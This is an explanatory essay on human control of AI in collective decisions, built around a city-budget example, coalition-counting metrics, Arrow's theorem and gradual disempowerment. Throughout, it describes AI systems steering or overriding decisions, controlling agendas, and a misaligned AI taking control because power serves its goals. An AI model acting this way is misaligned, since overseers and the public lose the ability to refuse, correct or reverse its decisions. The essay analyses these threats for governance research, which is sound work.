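# Whether advanced AI stays under human control or comes to steer collective decisions

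## What human control of AI means, and what it is for AI to steer a collective decision

Human control of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people can in practice understand, refuse, change and reverse the decisions in which AI systems take part. The legal right to decide is weaker, because a person can hold it and still have little effect on the result. This distinction is especially important for collective decisions, which bind a group and which the group makes by its own rules, such as a vote in parliament, a board resolution, a city budget or the ruling of a public agency. For decades computers did the arithmetic for such bodies. AI systems now also recommend what to do, and some choose and act within limits that people set.

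Collective decisions had artificial participants before AI. Governments, corporations and markets let people coordinate on a massive scale, but they also developed "interests of their own", as the economist Anton Korinek puts it in *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making* (2026). He describes AI systems as new actors that evolve faster than people can govern them and increasingly operate without a human in the loop, meaning a person who has to approve each step.

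### One budget, four roles for AI

Korinek orders the roles of AI in four stages: tool, adviser, delegated agent and autonomous actor. A city council could use AI in any of these roles when passing its yearly budget.

With AI as a tool, the finance office enters each department's request into a spreadsheet or an optimisation program, which totals them and calculates what a one per cent rise in property tax would bring in. People do everything else. They decide which projects deserve money, draft the alternatives, argue about them and vote. If a total looks wrong, someone can check it by hand.

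An AI adviser recommends and a human approves. Korinek's present-day examples are credit scoring and search ranking. The council's system now reads the requests, compares them with past spending and proposes a complete budget, with a note on why libraries should lose eight per cent. Councillors still judge, amend and vote on the proposal, but they no longer write the first draft. In *Two Models for Agentic AI* (2025), the economist Daron Acemoglu argues that the industry should build AI of this kind because it leaves humans "always in the driver's seat".

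When AI acts as a delegated agent, people set the objectives and the AI makes the decisions, as in algorithmic trading. The council votes on a short list of aims and limits: balance the books, keep ambulances within eight minutes of every address, and cut no department by more than five per cent. Within those limits, the system moves money between departments all year without further approval. The councillors write the objectives and check the results. This can go wrong at any of three steps that *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes: the council has to work out what it wants, convey it to the system, and rely on the system to turn the goal into the right actions. The council also has to leave the system some discretion, or there would be no point in delegating, but that discretion makes a misunderstanding more harmful.

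Acemoglu worries about how agents of this sort would bargain. Suppose the system also negotiates with the city's bus company and never concedes anything. If it were only an adviser, it might still recommend this hard line, but a councillor who has to face the drivers would decide whether to take it. An agent takes the hard line without waiting for that decision, and if the bus company has an agent that also never concedes, the talks may collapse and harm both sides.

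An autonomous actor interprets or sets the objectives itself. Korinek puts frontier AI systems in this category and, with a question mark, AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as broadly capable as a person). The council's system infers from complaints, traffic counts and old votes what the city's goals should be, and budgets for them. The council may go on meeting and voting, but whether its votes have any effect depends on the powers it kept beforehand, such as the power to stop payments or replace the system.

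Korinek thinks the economy is moving rapidly from AI advisers to AI agents that act on people's behalf, while his fellow economists have barely begun to think about anything beyond advisers. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) makes the same criticism, that economists have mostly studied AI as a tool that firms add to production.

The four stages describe who does which part of the work, not how much control people have. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people delegate all the time while keeping the means to alter objectives, rules and authority, and that meaningful agency does not require them to supervise every action. A council with a delegated agent, firm spending limits and a monthly review may well have more control than a council that approves an adviser's draft with little scrutiny. The essay chapter *Engineering the future*, from Keep The Future Human, accordingly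 uses "Tool AI" more broadly than Korinek uses "tool". It would allow quite powerful systems under that name, provided that people do not delegate the key decisions and that any autonomous part comes with a guarantee, meaning a probability of failure and a reason to believe that number.

### Formal authority and control in practice

Economists described the gap between the right to decide and actual control long before anyone applied it to AI. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the first formal authority and the second real authority. In their model a superior and a subordinate have to pick one project out of several, and each can spend effort on finding out what the projects are worth. The superior learns the facts with probability *E*, the subordinate with probability *e*. A superior who knows the facts picks her own favourite. A superior who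 does not know them does best to accept an informed subordinate's proposal, since a blind choice of her own could turn out far worse and their interests overlap at least a little. Before she subtracts the cost of her own study, her expected gain is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

where *B* is what her favourite project is worth to her, and *α* is the fraction of *B* that she can expect when the subordinate gets his way. The subordinate has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

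The same reasoning applies when the superior is a council and the subordinate is an AI adviser. If councillors fully understand one budget line in ten and the system understands nine in ten (the figures are invented), the system's proposal settles (1 − 0.1) × 0.9, or 81 per cent, of the lines, even though the council has the right to overrule any of them. This doesn't require councillors to be lazy or gullible, because approval is the sensible choice given what they know. Acemoglu's driver's seat is therefore less secure than it sounds.

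Aghion and Tirole list conditions that shift real authority from superiors to subordinates, and a council meets several of them. It has too many matters to study and too little time. Its members are also joint superiors who share the benefit of careful scrutiny, so each has less reason to do the reading. Authority also affects how much people learn. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an employer who wants a human to study the options. The employer has a reason to give that person the final say, even where the AI's choice would better match the employer's wishes, because people have more reason to prepare when they know their decision counts.

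People sometimes accept a machine's output even when their own information should lead them to reject it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that overseers who receive too many requests for approval may eventually approve by rule of thumb. It also warns against the "moral crumple zone", the anthropologist Madeleine Elish's term for an arrangement in which a person without meaningful control is included in the chain of decisions only to absorb the blame.

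Three tests help to distinguish human control of a decision from the appearance of control: whether people can understand the decision, refuse it and change it. Suppose an AI system drafts a city's budget. Councillors need not follow the system's internal calculations, but they should be able to explain why the library budget fell and what fact would have prevented the cut. They must also be able to reject the draft. If the legal deadline is tonight and no other draft exists, a "no" vote shuts down the city, so they can refuse in name only. Even a council that is free to reject the whole budget may be unable to amend one line without the system adjusting forty others in ways that no one can trace.

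The last test, reversal, is whether the council could stop or undo whatever is not yet final, and whether it could decide by other means next year. The test cannot require that every consequence be undone, because a council cannot unsell a school building, whoever advised the sale. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux argues that reversal might fail because people may have lost the skills it requires, and because systems used in many procedures at once are expensive to remove. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses separate quantities to distinguish present weakness from permanent loss. *H* runs from 0 to 1 and describes how much influence people have at a given time, while *Q* is the conditional probability that they keep or regain meaningful influence. A council that had a bad year with its new software might have a low *H* but still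 a high *Q*.

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements similar to these tests for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the rule on human oversight as it stood in July 2026. Under it, providers must deliver these systems in a form that lets overseers understand their capacities and limits, interpret the output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, disregard, override or reverse the output, and halt the system. The list has no separate item on changing a system's objectives. The rule requires that overseers be able to intervene, but a tired overseer with two hundred cases on the screen may not do so.

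### Steering and overriding

AI steers a decision when people keep formal authority but the AI determines much of the outcome through the options it offers, the information it supplies or the way it carries out the decision. In the council's case, the system might prepare three budgets that all close the same two libraries. It might instead supply a gloomy forecast of tax revenue, leading councillors to cut what they would otherwise have kept. Or the council might vote to repair the swimming pool, and the system might schedule the payments so late that the funding lapses. The minutes would record a human decision in each case. All of this could happen without any intent on the system's part.

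AI overrides a decision when its choice takes effect against what people decided or before they have a chance to intervene. In the first case, the council votes to keep the night bus and the system cancels the contract anyway. In the second, a system that moves money in milliseconds can commit the city's funds before a councillor has opened the file, without disobeying anyone. RAND's summary of *AI as Strategist* (2026), a study of AI in military and political strategy, warns that once machines make strategy at their own speed, human decision-makers may become "helpless observers".

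Safety researchers often distinguish passive from active loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes passive loss of control as people delegating important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, and active loss of control as systems behaving in ways that undermine control. This distinction does not match the one between steering and overriding exactly. It depends on what the system does about human oversight, whereas steering and overriding differ in whether people still make their own decision before the result occurs. For example, an opaque adviser steers and a system too fast for anyone to stop overrides, but both would count as passive loss of control.

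Many human finance directors also steer their councils, and the four tests apply to them as much as to software. But a finance director can answer questions in a meeting, and the council can dismiss her and hire a successor who knows the job.

### How a group loses control while its members feel free

A resident who asks a chatbot which bus pass to buy is making a personal choice. If the advice is poor, she bears the cost and can ignore the chatbot next time. The council's budget, by contrast, binds even the residents who opposed it. Still, *The Social Consequences of AI Delegation* (2026) argues that personal decisions made with AI can accumulate into social norms and collective outcomes, which then shape the data used to train later systems. For example, if thousands of residents let the same assistant draft their replies to the budget consultation, the council may mistake the assistant's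 tendencies for public opinion.

A group can also lose control to an AI that changes no one's opinions, if the AI controls which options reach the decision-makers and in what order. Boudreaux calls this agenda control the subtlest of the routes he studies, because people do not know about the options that AI has left out. The order of votes can also steer the outcome, even when everyone can see it. Korinek and Balwit recall the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 observation that majority votes between pairs of options need not produce a consistent ranking. For example, three councillors might have one pot of money to spend on libraries, roads or buses. The first ranks them libraries, roads, buses. The second ranks them roads, buses, libraries, and the third ranks them buses, libraries, roads. By two votes to one, libraries beat roads, roads beat buses, and buses beat libraries.

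If the council votes on two options first and then sets the winner against the remaining one, the option left out of the first vote always wins. So a system that sets the order of the votes can choose the result, even though every councillor votes sincerely and without pressure. Councillors could vote tactically, but only if they saw this coming. Each councillor feels free because they cast their own vote as they wish, but the group's control depends on whether the outcome would have been different if its members had wanted something else. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) turns this idea into a measure based on which sets of decision-makers can together settle an outcome.

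Delegating tasks to an AI system over time can have the same effect as letting it set the agenda. The parks committee hands the system its maintenance schedule, the transport committee its contracts, and the finance office its forecasts. Each step may be reasonable and save money, but Boudreaux says that thousands of them can add up to a situation in which no human really decides anything. Other writers call this process gradual disempowerment.

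### Which humans are in control

Even if the system passes every test, and the mayor's chief of staff is the person who can understand, refuse, change and reverse its decisions, something may still be wrong. Korinek and Balwit describe the possible problem by distinguishing direct alignment from social alignment. An AI system has direct alignment when it pursues the goals of its operator, the person or organisation that creates, runs and controls it. It has social alignment when it pursues goals consistent with those of society, with regard for everyone it affects.

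Two of their examples show the difference between direct and social alignment. Ted builds a program to screen job applicants and leaves out race because he wants no racial bias, but the program infers race from names and addresses and discriminates anyway. This is a failure of direct alignment, since Ted did not get what he wanted. Mark's recommendation system increases engagement on a social network, as he intended, but it also polarises users, and he keeps running it after he finds out. This is a failure of social alignment. Korinek's later slides classify a biased screening algorithm as a direct success but a social failure, because the operator in that version cares only about efficiency. The same biased output can therefore be either kind of failure, depending on what the operator wanted.

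The chief of staff at city hall might tell the system to save money where complaints are fewest, and the system might carry out that instruction perfectly, at the expense of districts whose residents have given up complaining. Better engineering would not help those districts. Korinek and Balwit attribute social misalignment to conflicts of interest and see laws, norms and institutions as the remedy. Social misalignment can also affect people outside the city, since a budget that suits every resident may result in untreated sewage flowing to the town downstream.

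Korinek and Balwit see two obstacles to having the operator instruct the AI to serve everybody. The first is Condorcet's cycle, because of which "what the city wants" may have no consistent meaning for some choices. They therefore ask only that AI respect the preferences on which a society broadly agrees. The second is the operator's power. A perfectly altruistic operator could in theory solve the problem, but if she misjudges what people want, or if they change their minds, "the supposed altruist would become a dictator", and the risk is significant where no democratic process can correct her. An AI that produces good results for the public is therefore not necessarily under public control.

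Definitions of "loss of control" differ on who loses it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) refers to developers who can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans who lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, whose wording *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts, refers to systems "outside of anyone's control", over which people could regain control only at extreme cost, if at all. These definitions suit their purpose of identifying a runaway system, but none of them covers an AI that perfectly obeys five people, which can still take decisions away from everyone else.

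The five people need not have planned it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a multi-round expert survey, describes a scenario in which the public delegates more and more to tools owned by the same two companies, whose owners gain influence as a by-product. *Keep The Future Human* names companies, governments and the AI systems themselves as places where power might collect, and says that most of humanity loses control in any of these cases. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hitzig and Brynjolfsson, 2025) states as a principle of organisational design that knowledge and decisions belong in the same place. If AI gathers at city hall what only district offices used to know, that principle favours making the decisions at city hall too.

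### What different kinds of evidence can show

Formal theory works out what follows from stated assumptions. Aghion and Tirole can prove that an ill-informed superior does well to approve a subordinate's proposal, but finding out how many councils are ill-informed requires observing people. Experiments that randomly assign participants to different conditions can establish that an AI's output changed their choices, but the settings are usually artificial. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) uses a minimal decision environment to isolate one behavioural mechanism, and its AI systems made no real predictions. Such a design can reveal a good deal about human psychology but rather little about how a council with staff, party discipline and an upcoming election makes decisions.

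Records of everyday use show what people hand over to AI when no experimenter has set the task, often on a large scale, but they seldom show what someone would have decided alone or whether they checked the answer elsewhere. Case reports follow one failure through an institution in detail. A single good report proves that such a failure can happen, but not how often, because investigators study failures rather than uneventful years. Surveys measure beliefs, so an expert's estimate of the probability that humans will lose control of AI is a judgement about the future and should carry less weight than an observation. Economic models can trace how advanced AI would affect wages, growth or welfare, but their results are only as good as their assumptions, including any about who is in control.

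## A mathematical measure of who decides

Formal theory can make collective control precise enough to measure. Moon and Boudreaux, a mathematician and a policy researcher at the US research nonprofit RAND, do this with social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into one decision. They add AI systems to the groups and study how small changes shift the power to decide. They want to track collective human agency, which Robert Maginnis paraphrases in The Washington Stand's *When the Machine Decides* (2026) as humanity's capacity to make consequential choices about shared resources, institutions and the social environment.

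### Decisive coalitions

The model is built from decisive coalitions, which are sets of decision-makers whose agreement settles the outcome whatever the others want. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive. Adding members never stops a coalition being decisive, so a list of the minimal ones is enough to describe who has power. A decisive coalition can have a single member, whom *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016), a paper on combining the beliefs of several agents, calls a dictator.

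Take a city council with nine members who decide by simple majority and never abstain. Any five of them can pass a motion, and none of the five is dispensable. The number of minimal coalitions is therefore the number of ways to choose five members out of nine:

9! / (5! × 4!) = 126

Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition. Size is the number of members who have to agree, and composition is how many of them are people and how many are AI systems. In this council the distribution is even, since each member belongs to 70 of the 126 minimal coalitions. If the council changed its rules so that no motion could pass without the mayor, who is one of the nine, only the 70 minimal coalitions that include her would remain. They would still have five members each, all of them people, so only the distribution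 would reflect her new power.

Counting coalitions this way requires a known list of members, a known set of options and a fixed rule for deciding between them. It also requires treating an AI as a member with preferences, though only in the sense that it supports one option over another. The count ignores how likely members are to agree, so a coalition of five rivals counts the same as one of five allies. These assumptions are easier to accept for a council vote than for an agency ruling that a dozen officials and several programs have each shaped a little.

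### Removing people and adding AI

Human disenfranchisement, as Moon and Boudreaux call it, reduces the number of people who decide. If the council leaves four seats empty because software now does those members' work, the remaining five people decide by a majority of three, which makes ten minimal coalitions. All ten are still entirely human, so counting AI members would not show the change.

AI enfranchisement means that AI systems gain decision-making power of their own. No city needs to give a chatbot a seat for this to happen, because an AI can become a member in effect if the others treat its assessment as a vote. If AI systems replace people one at a time on the nine-member council, the number of minimal coalitions stays at 126, but their composition changes:

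| AI members | People | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 126 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 56 | 70 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 21 | 105 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 120 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 125 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 125 | 1 |

With three AI members, only 6 of the 126 minimal coalitions are all human, although people hold two thirds of the seats. With five AI members, no minimal coalition is all human, and the AI systems can decide alone.

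The more all-human coalitions there are, the more people can disagree with each other and still decide without AI votes. When eight people sit with one AI, three can dissent and the other five can still decide without it. Six people can have only one dissenter, and five must all agree. If the six split four to two, the AI members choose the winner.

Moon and Boudreaux say their metrics can help detect nonlinear acceleration. In this example, the count falls most at the first replacement, which removes 70 all-human coalitions, while the replacement that ends the human majority removes only one. The count is therefore a sensitive early warning but a poor guide to how close people are to losing their majority.

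Human control can also shrink without anyone losing a seat. If the council kept its nine human members and added eight AI members, a majority would be nine out of seventeen, and only one of the 24,310 minimal winning coalitions would be all human. The nine people could still outvote the AI members, but only if they were unanimous.

These figures treat every AI member as a separate decision-maker, which may be wrong. If the three AI members of the nine-member council run on the same model and always vote alike, they are one member with three votes. A minimal coalition is then either this bloc plus any two people or any five people without it, which makes 21 minimal coalitions instead of 126. The six people can vote yes or no in 64 different ways, and the bloc's vote decides the result in 50 of them. A single person's vote decides it in only 10 of the 64 ways the bloc and the other five people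 can vote. The bloc has three times as many votes as a person but is decisive five times as often. Anyone who applies the model therefore has to decide first who counts as a separate member.

### Agenda control

An AI can also determine the outcome without replacing anyone or casting a vote. Take the earlier voting cycle over libraries, roads and buses, and call the options A, B and C, so that the three voters rank them ABC, BCA and CAB. Any two voters form a minimal coalition, and all three are human, so neither the size nor the composition of the coalitions gives cause for concern. Yet whoever orders the votes can pick the winner:

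| First vote | Sincere winner of the first vote | Sincere final result | Final result if voters look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | C | B |
| B against C | B | A | C |
| C against A | C | B | A |

Voters who look ahead work out how the final vote would go before they cast their first. If A meets B first, A would then lose to C, while B would beat C. A first-round vote for A is therefore in effect a vote for C, and since two of the three voters prefer B to C, B wins. Tactical voting still leaves the choice with the agenda-setter, who only has to know that the voters are tactical and pick a different row of the table.

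Control over the order matters only when the rankings produce a cycle. Three voters can rank three options in 216 combinations, 12 of which produce a cycle. In the other 204, one option beats both others and wins in any order. If every combination were equally likely, the order would matter one time in eighteen.

Control over which options people see is more powerful because it works even without a cycle. An AI could make the runner-up win by leaving out the option that would have beaten all the others. In a RAND interview, Boudreaux describes a threshold at which AI has shaped all the options that reach people, and "humans would no longer be in charge".

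An AI can also steer a decision without hiding anything if it alone can make proposals. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025) models a mediator that proposes compromises for other agents to vote on. In its simplest version, an agent supports a proposal that is closer to its ideal than the existing position. Suppose that a library opens 20 hours a week and that three councillors would ideally like 25, 30 and 45 hours. The councillors who want 30 and 45 will both accept anything between 20 and 40, and together they form a majority. If the AI makes a single proposal that the councillors cannot amend, it can therefore get any number of hours in that range approved. If they could make amendments, 30 would beat every other figure in a majority vote. The right to amend matters more in this example than the right to vote, which is one reason to ask whether people can change a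 decision as well as refuse it.

Agencies may already use AI in ways that could grow into agenda control. The Revolving Door Project, an American advocacy group critical of the Trump administration's use of AI, reports that AI tools sort public comments on proposed federal rules. Sorting becomes agenda control if it determines which objections officials see. An agenda can also narrow without anyone excluding anything. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in post-AGI governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that governments' preference for visible crises over hidden structural risks could itself gradually and irreversibly remove people from decisions about resources.

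### The terminal state and Arrow's theorem

Moon and Boudreaux identify a formal end to this process, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices and outsiders have no part in any decision. The nine-member council reaches this state if five seats go to copies of one AI model that always vote alike, because the copies can always outvote the four people. Counting the copies as separate members would give the same council 126 minimal coalitions and make it look very far from this state.

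The terminal state is closely related to a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950, which *(Im)possibility of Collective Intelligence* (2022) describes as the basis of modern social choice theory. Arrow considered rules that turn the rankings of a finite group of people into one ranking for the group, with at least three options. He set four conditions:

- The rule has to work for any rankings the members may have.
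- If everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
- How the group ranks A against B depends only on how its members rank those two.
- The group's ranking is consistent, so if it puts A at least level with B, and B at least level with C, it puts A at least level with C.

Arrow proved that every rule that meets all four conditions makes one member a dictator. The only minimal coalition then consists of the dictator alone.

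The voting cycle shows why. Suppose that voters 1 and 3 are together decisive, and so are voters 1 and 2. With the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, voters 1 and 3 put A above B for the group, and voters 1 and 2 put B above C. Consistency then requires the group to put A above C, but voter 1 is the only one who wants that. So voter 1 has prevailed against both of the others. Because the group's ranking of A and C may not depend on what anyone thinks of B, voter 1 will prevail whenever the three divide in this way over A and C. A further step extends the power from this pair to all pairs. (*Impossibility in Belief Merging* shows something similar for beliefs, where a coalition that is decisive in one case stays decisive when the case changes slightly.)

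By the same reasoning, the overlap of any two decisive coalitions must also be decisive. Taking overlaps repeatedly leaves a single minimal coalition. Under Arrow's full consistency condition, that coalition is one person. A weaker condition, which applies to clear preferences but not to ties, allows a larger group whose members can each block a decision. Social choice theorists call this an oligarchy, and it matches the terminal state more closely than a dictatorship does.

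Majority rule avoids the terminal state because it breaks the consistency condition and sometimes produces cycles, which also allow an agenda-setter to pick the winner. A council might want software to remove the contradictions from its decisions, but if the software satisfied Arrow's other conditions, it could do so only by giving one member's ranking priority over everyone else's. The council can avoid this by relaxing a different condition, for instance by letting members score the options instead of ranking them. Cycles also can't arise on some questions, such as library hours when every member prefers a figure closer to their own ideal.

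Arrow's theorem concerns decision rules at a single moment, and it does not predict that councils drift towards dictatorship as they adopt AI. It does suggest that better technology will not remove the conflict between his conditions. *(Im)possibility of Collective Intelligence* derives a version of the theorem for machine learning and concludes that more data and larger models would not be enough to escape it. Moon and Boudreaux add AI to the group that decides, whereas *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) applies social choice theory to a deployed AI system as the rule that turns people's preferences into an outcome. An AI acting as the rule could determine which human members of a council are decisive without having a seat on it.

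### Where the count and human control come apart

The terminal state does not require any AI. If three generals must all agree but can ignore everyone else, they form a single minimal coalition that decides every choice. A podcast summary by Zershaaneh Qureshi describes how AI could help a small elite gradually reach such a position, as inequality grows and people become less able to understand the world. The composition metric would class such a coalition as fully human, although most people would have lost control.

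The definition alone also fits some arrangements that few would call a loss of control. If a jury can reach a verdict only when all twelve members agree, its one minimal coalition is the whole jury. Every juror has a veto, so none is powerless. Distinguishing the jury from the generals requires knowing the coalition's size and who is outside it, so the number of minimal coalitions alone is a poor measure of how far a group is from danger.

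Composition has a similar weakness, because it does not reflect whom an AI serves. Suppose every citizen had an AI delegate in an assembly that voted as its owner would, and the owner could correct or overrule it at any time. Every minimal coalition would consist of AI systems, but people might control the outcome better than they do through an elected council that ignores them. If the delegates secretly followed their manufacturer's wishes instead, the composition would be the same. The metrics identify who is decisive but do not measure whether the decisions are good for people.

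Influence through advice is harder for the model to capture, which matters because most public bodies first use AI for advice. The AI adviser that settled 81 per cent of the budget lines in the earlier invented example has no vote, so all 126 minimal coalitions would still consist only of humans. One could count the adviser as a member, but someone would have to decide how much influence is enough for membership, because the mathematics doesn't determine it. Measuring an adviser's influence requires experiments on how people respond to advice.

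People may also lose control without any coalition gaining it. The essay *gradual paths to collective flourishing*, published on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, distinguishes between a narrow actor capturing collective decisions and competition eroding human control. In the second case, each firm or government hands over a little more control to AI because its rivals do, and no coalition is strong enough to stop them all. There may be many decisive coalitions within each firm but none for the economy as a whole. A measure of distance from a single all-powerful coalition could miss this kind of loss of control.

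The claim that lost agency may be impossible to recover is only partly mathematical. A coalition that is decisive for every choice also decides who may decide in future, so under the rules outsiders can regain power only if the coalition agrees. This is close to the first reason Boudreaux gives in the RAND interview, that AI systems in control would have to decide to hand power back. But it applies only once the terminal state has arrived, and it doesn't rule out that people might break the rules or switch the system off. His other reasons, lost skills and the cost of removing embedded systems, are claims about people and organisations that can't be proved by counting coalitions. Some models of learning and forgetting, rather than voting, do contain tipping points, for human capability in Park, Kim and Han's *The enrichment paradox* (2026) and for shared knowledge in MIT Stone Center's *AI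 and Collective Knowledge* (2026).

### Agency audits and participation thresholds

Developers already test new AI models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks. Boudreaux wants governments, companies and researchers to also test how a model would affect human decision-making in the settings where people plan to use it. In June 2026 he told RAND that he and his colleagues were developing these "agency audits". He would look at trends in how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and whether the AI handles one task or many. Override rates will be hard to interpret, because people rarely overrule an AI if it is nearly always right or if they have stopped checking it.

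No government or company appears to have published an audit of this kind. The similarly named *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) instead tests how well AI assistants support their users' agency. An assistant could do well on such a test by encouraging each councillor to think independently, even while another program decided which proposals reached the council.

Moon and Boudreaux also suggest that policymakers consider participation thresholds, which require a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions, in areas such as democratic government, military applications and critical infrastructure. How well a threshold protects human control depends on its wording. Suppose that the council with five AI members and four people requires every winning majority to include at least three people. The AI systems can no longer decide alone, and any two people can block a motion. But the four people still can't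 pass anything without an AI vote. The council would need another rule to let people pass motions by themselves.

Maginnis, writing for The Washington Stand, an outlet of the conservative Christian Family Research Council, urges the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to set enforceable minimum thresholds. He presents this as RAND's own recommendation, but the RAND proposal only suggests that bodies like NIST could measure the composition of coalitions alongside the reliability and security of AI systems.

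No public body appears to have adopted participation thresholds based on the model, though the EU's AI Act contains a similar, narrow rule. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match from a high-risk remote biometric identification system until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Moon and Boudreaux would also test whether an organisation could restore human decision-making if it had to. To pass, it would need to keep its institutional knowledge, people with the necessary expertise, and a way for those people to deliberate together.

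## Why control might be given up, neglected or taken

Counting decisive coalitions can show that power has moved from people to AI systems, but not why. Writers on AI risk describe three ways this could happen. People may give up control to avoid being overtaken by rivals who leave decisions to AI. They may neglect it until they no longer know how to take a decision back, even though they still have the right to. Or a capable AI system with the wrong goals may take control, because power is useful for almost any goal.

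### Giving up control to keep up with rivals

Competition could push people out of decisions without any malice or malfunction. The argument has four premises:

1. Organisations compete: firms for customers, parties for votes, states for wealth and military strength.
2. In a growing number of decisions, waiting for a person makes the result slower, more expensive or worse.
3. Organisations that accept this handicap lose ground to those that don't.
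4. No enforceable rule makes all of them keep people involved.

If all four are true, only organisations that removed people from their decisions will survive, even if every director would have preferred that no organisation had done so.

*Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes how people might gradually lose control to AI. A financial firm installs AI trading systems and beats firms with human traders, while politicians win elections with AI advisers. These early adopters gain influence, so their competitors copy them. Later, a corporate board tries to change direction against its AI's advice, and the share price plummets because the AI had the better strategy. The directors keep their formal authority, but they can't justify to shareholders the losses from overruling the AI.

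A lot depends on whether human involvement causes a single loss or a loss every year. As an invented example, suppose that two firms start with half the market each and only one keeps people in its decisions. If this shrinks the firm by a tenth once but doesn't slow its later growth, it keeps 47 per cent of the market. If it slows the firm's growth from 5 to 3 per cent a year, its share falls to 28 per cent after fifty years and continues towards zero. In a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* on the web forum LessWrong, one participant borrows an argument from the AI researcher Paul Christiano to defend the view that the loss happens once. People who refuse to listen to AI advice would lose influence, but only once, because others would listen and keep theirs. The competition argument requires a loss every year, and neither side offers a measurement.

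Rivals who see the trap could also agree to avoid it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, points out that only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and that their leaders will face the same choice repeatedly. This repetition can make an agreement worth keeping. Suppose two rivals each earn 3 a year if both keep people involved and 2 if neither does. If only one drops people, it earns 4 and the other earns 1. In a single year, each earns more by dropping people, whatever the other does. But if one breach ends the agreement permanently, a rival that breaks it gains 1 that year and loses 1 in every later year. Keeping the agreement then pays as long as the rivals value each year's earnings at least half as much as the previous year's.

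This reasoning fails if a rival can hide the breach, or if a one-year lead is enough to win permanently. Some participants in the LessWrong discussion doubt that people would coordinate even with ample warning, and climate change is the obvious precedent. A critic replies that the climate outlook is less bleak than they suggest, and asks why the world is so prosperous if coordination is so hard. The competition argument is weaker within a country, where a regulator can detect and punish breaches, than between states, which have no regulator above them.

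### How economies, cultures and states could stop needing people

In 2025 the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended this reasoning from single organisations to whole societies and introduced the term gradual disempowerment. They start from the claim that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well. Votes and consumer spending help keep it that way, and so does these systems' dependence on human work and thought. If AI replaces that work, one of the reasons these systems serve people disappears.

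Firms need workers, so they pay wages. People spend those wages, and firms decide what to produce based on that spending. If AI does the work more cheaply, people lose both their wages and their part in business decisions, and firms can produce to meet other demands.

Culture has had a similar safeguard, because a belief that stopped its followers from working or staying alive would tend to die out with them. But if AI systems produce most of the stories, news and companionship, ideas can spread without healthy human followers. Media companies might also use AI to make ever more addictive content, which could change what people want.

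Governments need their citizens' labour and the taxes on it, which gives them a reason to let citizens have a say. *Position*, a version of Kulveit and colleagues' paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure its citizens are represented. The closest existing comparison is rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil.

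Losing control in one domain weakens people's defences in the others. Companies enriched by AI can press governments for favourable laws. Governments can use AI to influence what people read and believe. People whose beliefs and habits AI has shaped may find it harder to organise votes or strikes to restore their share of the economy, and strikes are useless once employers no longer need the workers. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of control could become permanent and might even end in human extinction. They add that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to stop the process, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

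The weakest step in the argument is the inference that institutions will stop serving people once they no longer need people's work. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs and who expect to become pensioners themselves. No society has yet tested whether voting rights would survive if hardly anyone had economic leverage.

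### Owners, voters and AI advisers as safeguards

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* contains the most detailed criticism of the argument. People would lose their wages, but some would still own the companies, data centres and land. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to these owners, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax them. Owners would also influence culture through what they buy, even if AI produced all of it. Politicians and company heads would keep their formal powers. On this view, a few people would probably end up with extreme power. The notes' guess is that everyone losing power, with the technical alignment problem solved, is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

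That outcome would still end collective control, just as an AI that obeys only five people would. Ownership also gives less control than the word suggests. In the LessWrong discussion, one of the paper's authors says he knows very little about what the companies he has invested in are doing, and suspects that many chief executives don't understand most of what happens in theirs. His critic replies that companies still mostly serve their shareholders. Both can be right, because shareholders can benefit from a company without controlling it.

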